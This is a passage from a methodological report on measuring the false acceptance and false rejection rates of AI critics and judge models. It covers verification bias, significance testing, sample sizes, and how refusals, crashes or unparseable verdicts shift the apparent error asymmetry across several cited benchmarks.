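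Nobody knows which items are flawed until someone has labelled them, and at π = 0.9, finding 100 flawed items takes about 1,000 labels. Labelling mostly the items that the critic rejected finds flaws with fewer labels, because flaws are concentrated there, but it can reverse which error rate appears higher. Out of 1,000 items, L rejects 105, of which 60 are flawed, and accepts 895, of which 40 are flawed. Its true FAR is therefore 40% and its true FRR is 5%. Suppose we label all 105 rejected items and a random 100 of the accepted ones. The sample would contain about 64 flawed items, of which L accepted only four or five, so the apparent FAR would be 7% and the apparent FRR would be 32%.

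Medical statisticians call this verification bias. The remedy is to count each labelled accepted item 8.95 times, because 100 of them represent 895. This gives the correct rates on average, but the FAR then depends heavily on those four or five items.

#### Testing whether FAR and FRR differ

If the correct and flawed items are independent samples, the test divides FAR − FRR by the square root of the variance above. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In Blocksworld, GPT-4's FAR was 3.1 points above its FRR with a standard error of 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 10 points. The error counts, 64 and 24, make the asymmetry look much clearer only because most of the plans were wrong.

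McNemar's test compares the two counts directly, so it tests whether the critic accepts as many items as are truly correct, rather than whether its two error rates are equal. In Game of 24, it would give strong evidence that the critic is too lenient (*z* of about 4.6), while the test on the rates gives strong evidence that it is too strict (*z* of about −7.5). Both values are probably too extreme, since the 4,100 expressions came from at most 1,000 puzzles.

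In the code-review study, each requirement appears once with correct code and once with buggy code, so the two classes are not independent. Evaluators with data like this should resample whole requirements and recalculate the difference each time.

STARD also includes an item on how authors chose their sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between an FAR of 25% and an FRR of 15%, a study needs about 250 items in each class. MBPP and Game of 24 have more than that, but the graph-coloring test and the two Blocksworld tests have only 103 to 155 correct items each, and Hard2Verify has about 42 fully correct proofs.

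### When the critic gives no verdict

A critic may crash, refuse, run out of space or write output that the evaluators' software cannot read. How evaluators treat these cases can create an asymmetry that isn't in the critic's verdicts.

Suppose E judges 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions. The flawed ones are longer and more confused, so E gives no verdict on 20 of them but on only five of the correct ones. It has its usual error rates of 20% on the rest.

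| Treatment of missing verdicts | FAR | FRR | FAR − FRR (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Dropped** | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| **Counted as half an acceptance** | 26% | 21.5% | +4.5 |
| **Counted as wrong** | 36% | 24% | +12 |
| **Defaulted to "correct"** | 36% | 19% | +17 |
| **Defaulted to "incorrect"** | 16% | 24% | −8 |

The same 175 verdicts can make E look even-handed, lenient or strict.

**Counting a missing verdict as half**, as Zhou and colleagues do, treats the two possible verdicts as equally likely. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), in which models decide whether code has a security flaw, provides some support for this. Three judge models each read about 5,200 outputs that lacked a verdict line and interpreted 44–57% as "vulnerable" and 43–55% as "not vulnerable". But FAR and FRR depend on the separate splits for vulnerable and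 safe code, which could still differ.

**Counting a missing decision as wrong** stops a critic from improving its score by skipping hard items. *VerifierBench* and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, both use this rule. However, 1 − TNR and 1 − TPR then include missing decisions, so they are only upper limits on the FAR and FRR, as with the GPT-6 Astra figures above. In *VerifierBench*, explicit rejections made up as little as 57% of one model's failures to accept correct solutions, and the rest were missing decisions.

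Ning and colleagues also give no credit for missing verdicts, but they publish false acceptances separately. For programs written by DeepSeek Pro and tested on tasks with changed starting conditions, their scores imply a TNR of 92.2%. The FAR was 3.7%, lower than the 7.8% we would get by subtracting the TNR from 100%, because the program returned "Unknown" or an error in the remaining 4.2% of cases.

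Dropping missing verdicts gives accurate rates for the items the critic judged, but these may be the easy ones, and two critics may be scored on different items. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures whether judges change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded, drops refusals. To guard against these problems, it repeats each comparison using only the items that every judge answered, and it adds a worst-case score that counts each refusal as a disagreement.

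Rerunning failed cases for only some models can also make a comparison unequal. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that compare pairs of answers, reran unreadable verdicts from Claude and Gemini but left GPT-4.1's as missing. One unreadable GPT-4.1 verdict removed its prompt from every comparison involving the affected condition.

**Default verdicts** often come from the software without anyone having chosen them. If a checker crashes on every item and the software records each crash as "not accepted", the checker gets a perfect FAR of 0%. Xin therefore prints "N/A" where a checker never returned a verdict. One checker in that study gave no verdict on any of 634 answers in set notation, though it accepted every correct answer it could parse.

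Voting rules contain defaults too. With 14 validators, requiring at least ten "valid" votes is the same as rejecting feedback that gets at least five "invalid" votes, if everyone votes. A missing vote counts as "invalid" under the first rule and "valid" under the second. Defaulting to "invalid" hurt the results in Jain and colleagues' study, because few of their items were truly invalid.

The software that reads verdicts can record one even when the judge never finished its answer. If *SLMJury*'s program finds no clear verdict, it takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" in the text as the verdict. If a judge ran out of space after writing "I will check whether this is correct", the program would probably record that it accepted the solution.

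If a critic is part of a working system, the evaluation should treat a missing verdict as the system would. For example, if a filter discards a solution when the critic crashes, the evaluation should count that as a rejection. Otherwise, evaluators can report the number of missing verdicts in each class and give the lowest and highest possible error rates. For E in the example, FAR is between 16% and 36% and FRR is between 19% and 24%, so the direction of the asymmetry is unknown.

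In the Blocksworld results, the published accuracy implies 53 more errors than the two error counts do, and the gap is unexplained. Perhaps 53 verdicts were unusable and counted against accuracy only, or the gap could be a misprint. By the same calculation, the FAR would be 34% instead of 18.6% if all 53 were false acceptances, and the FRR would be 50% instead of 15.5% if they were all false rejections.
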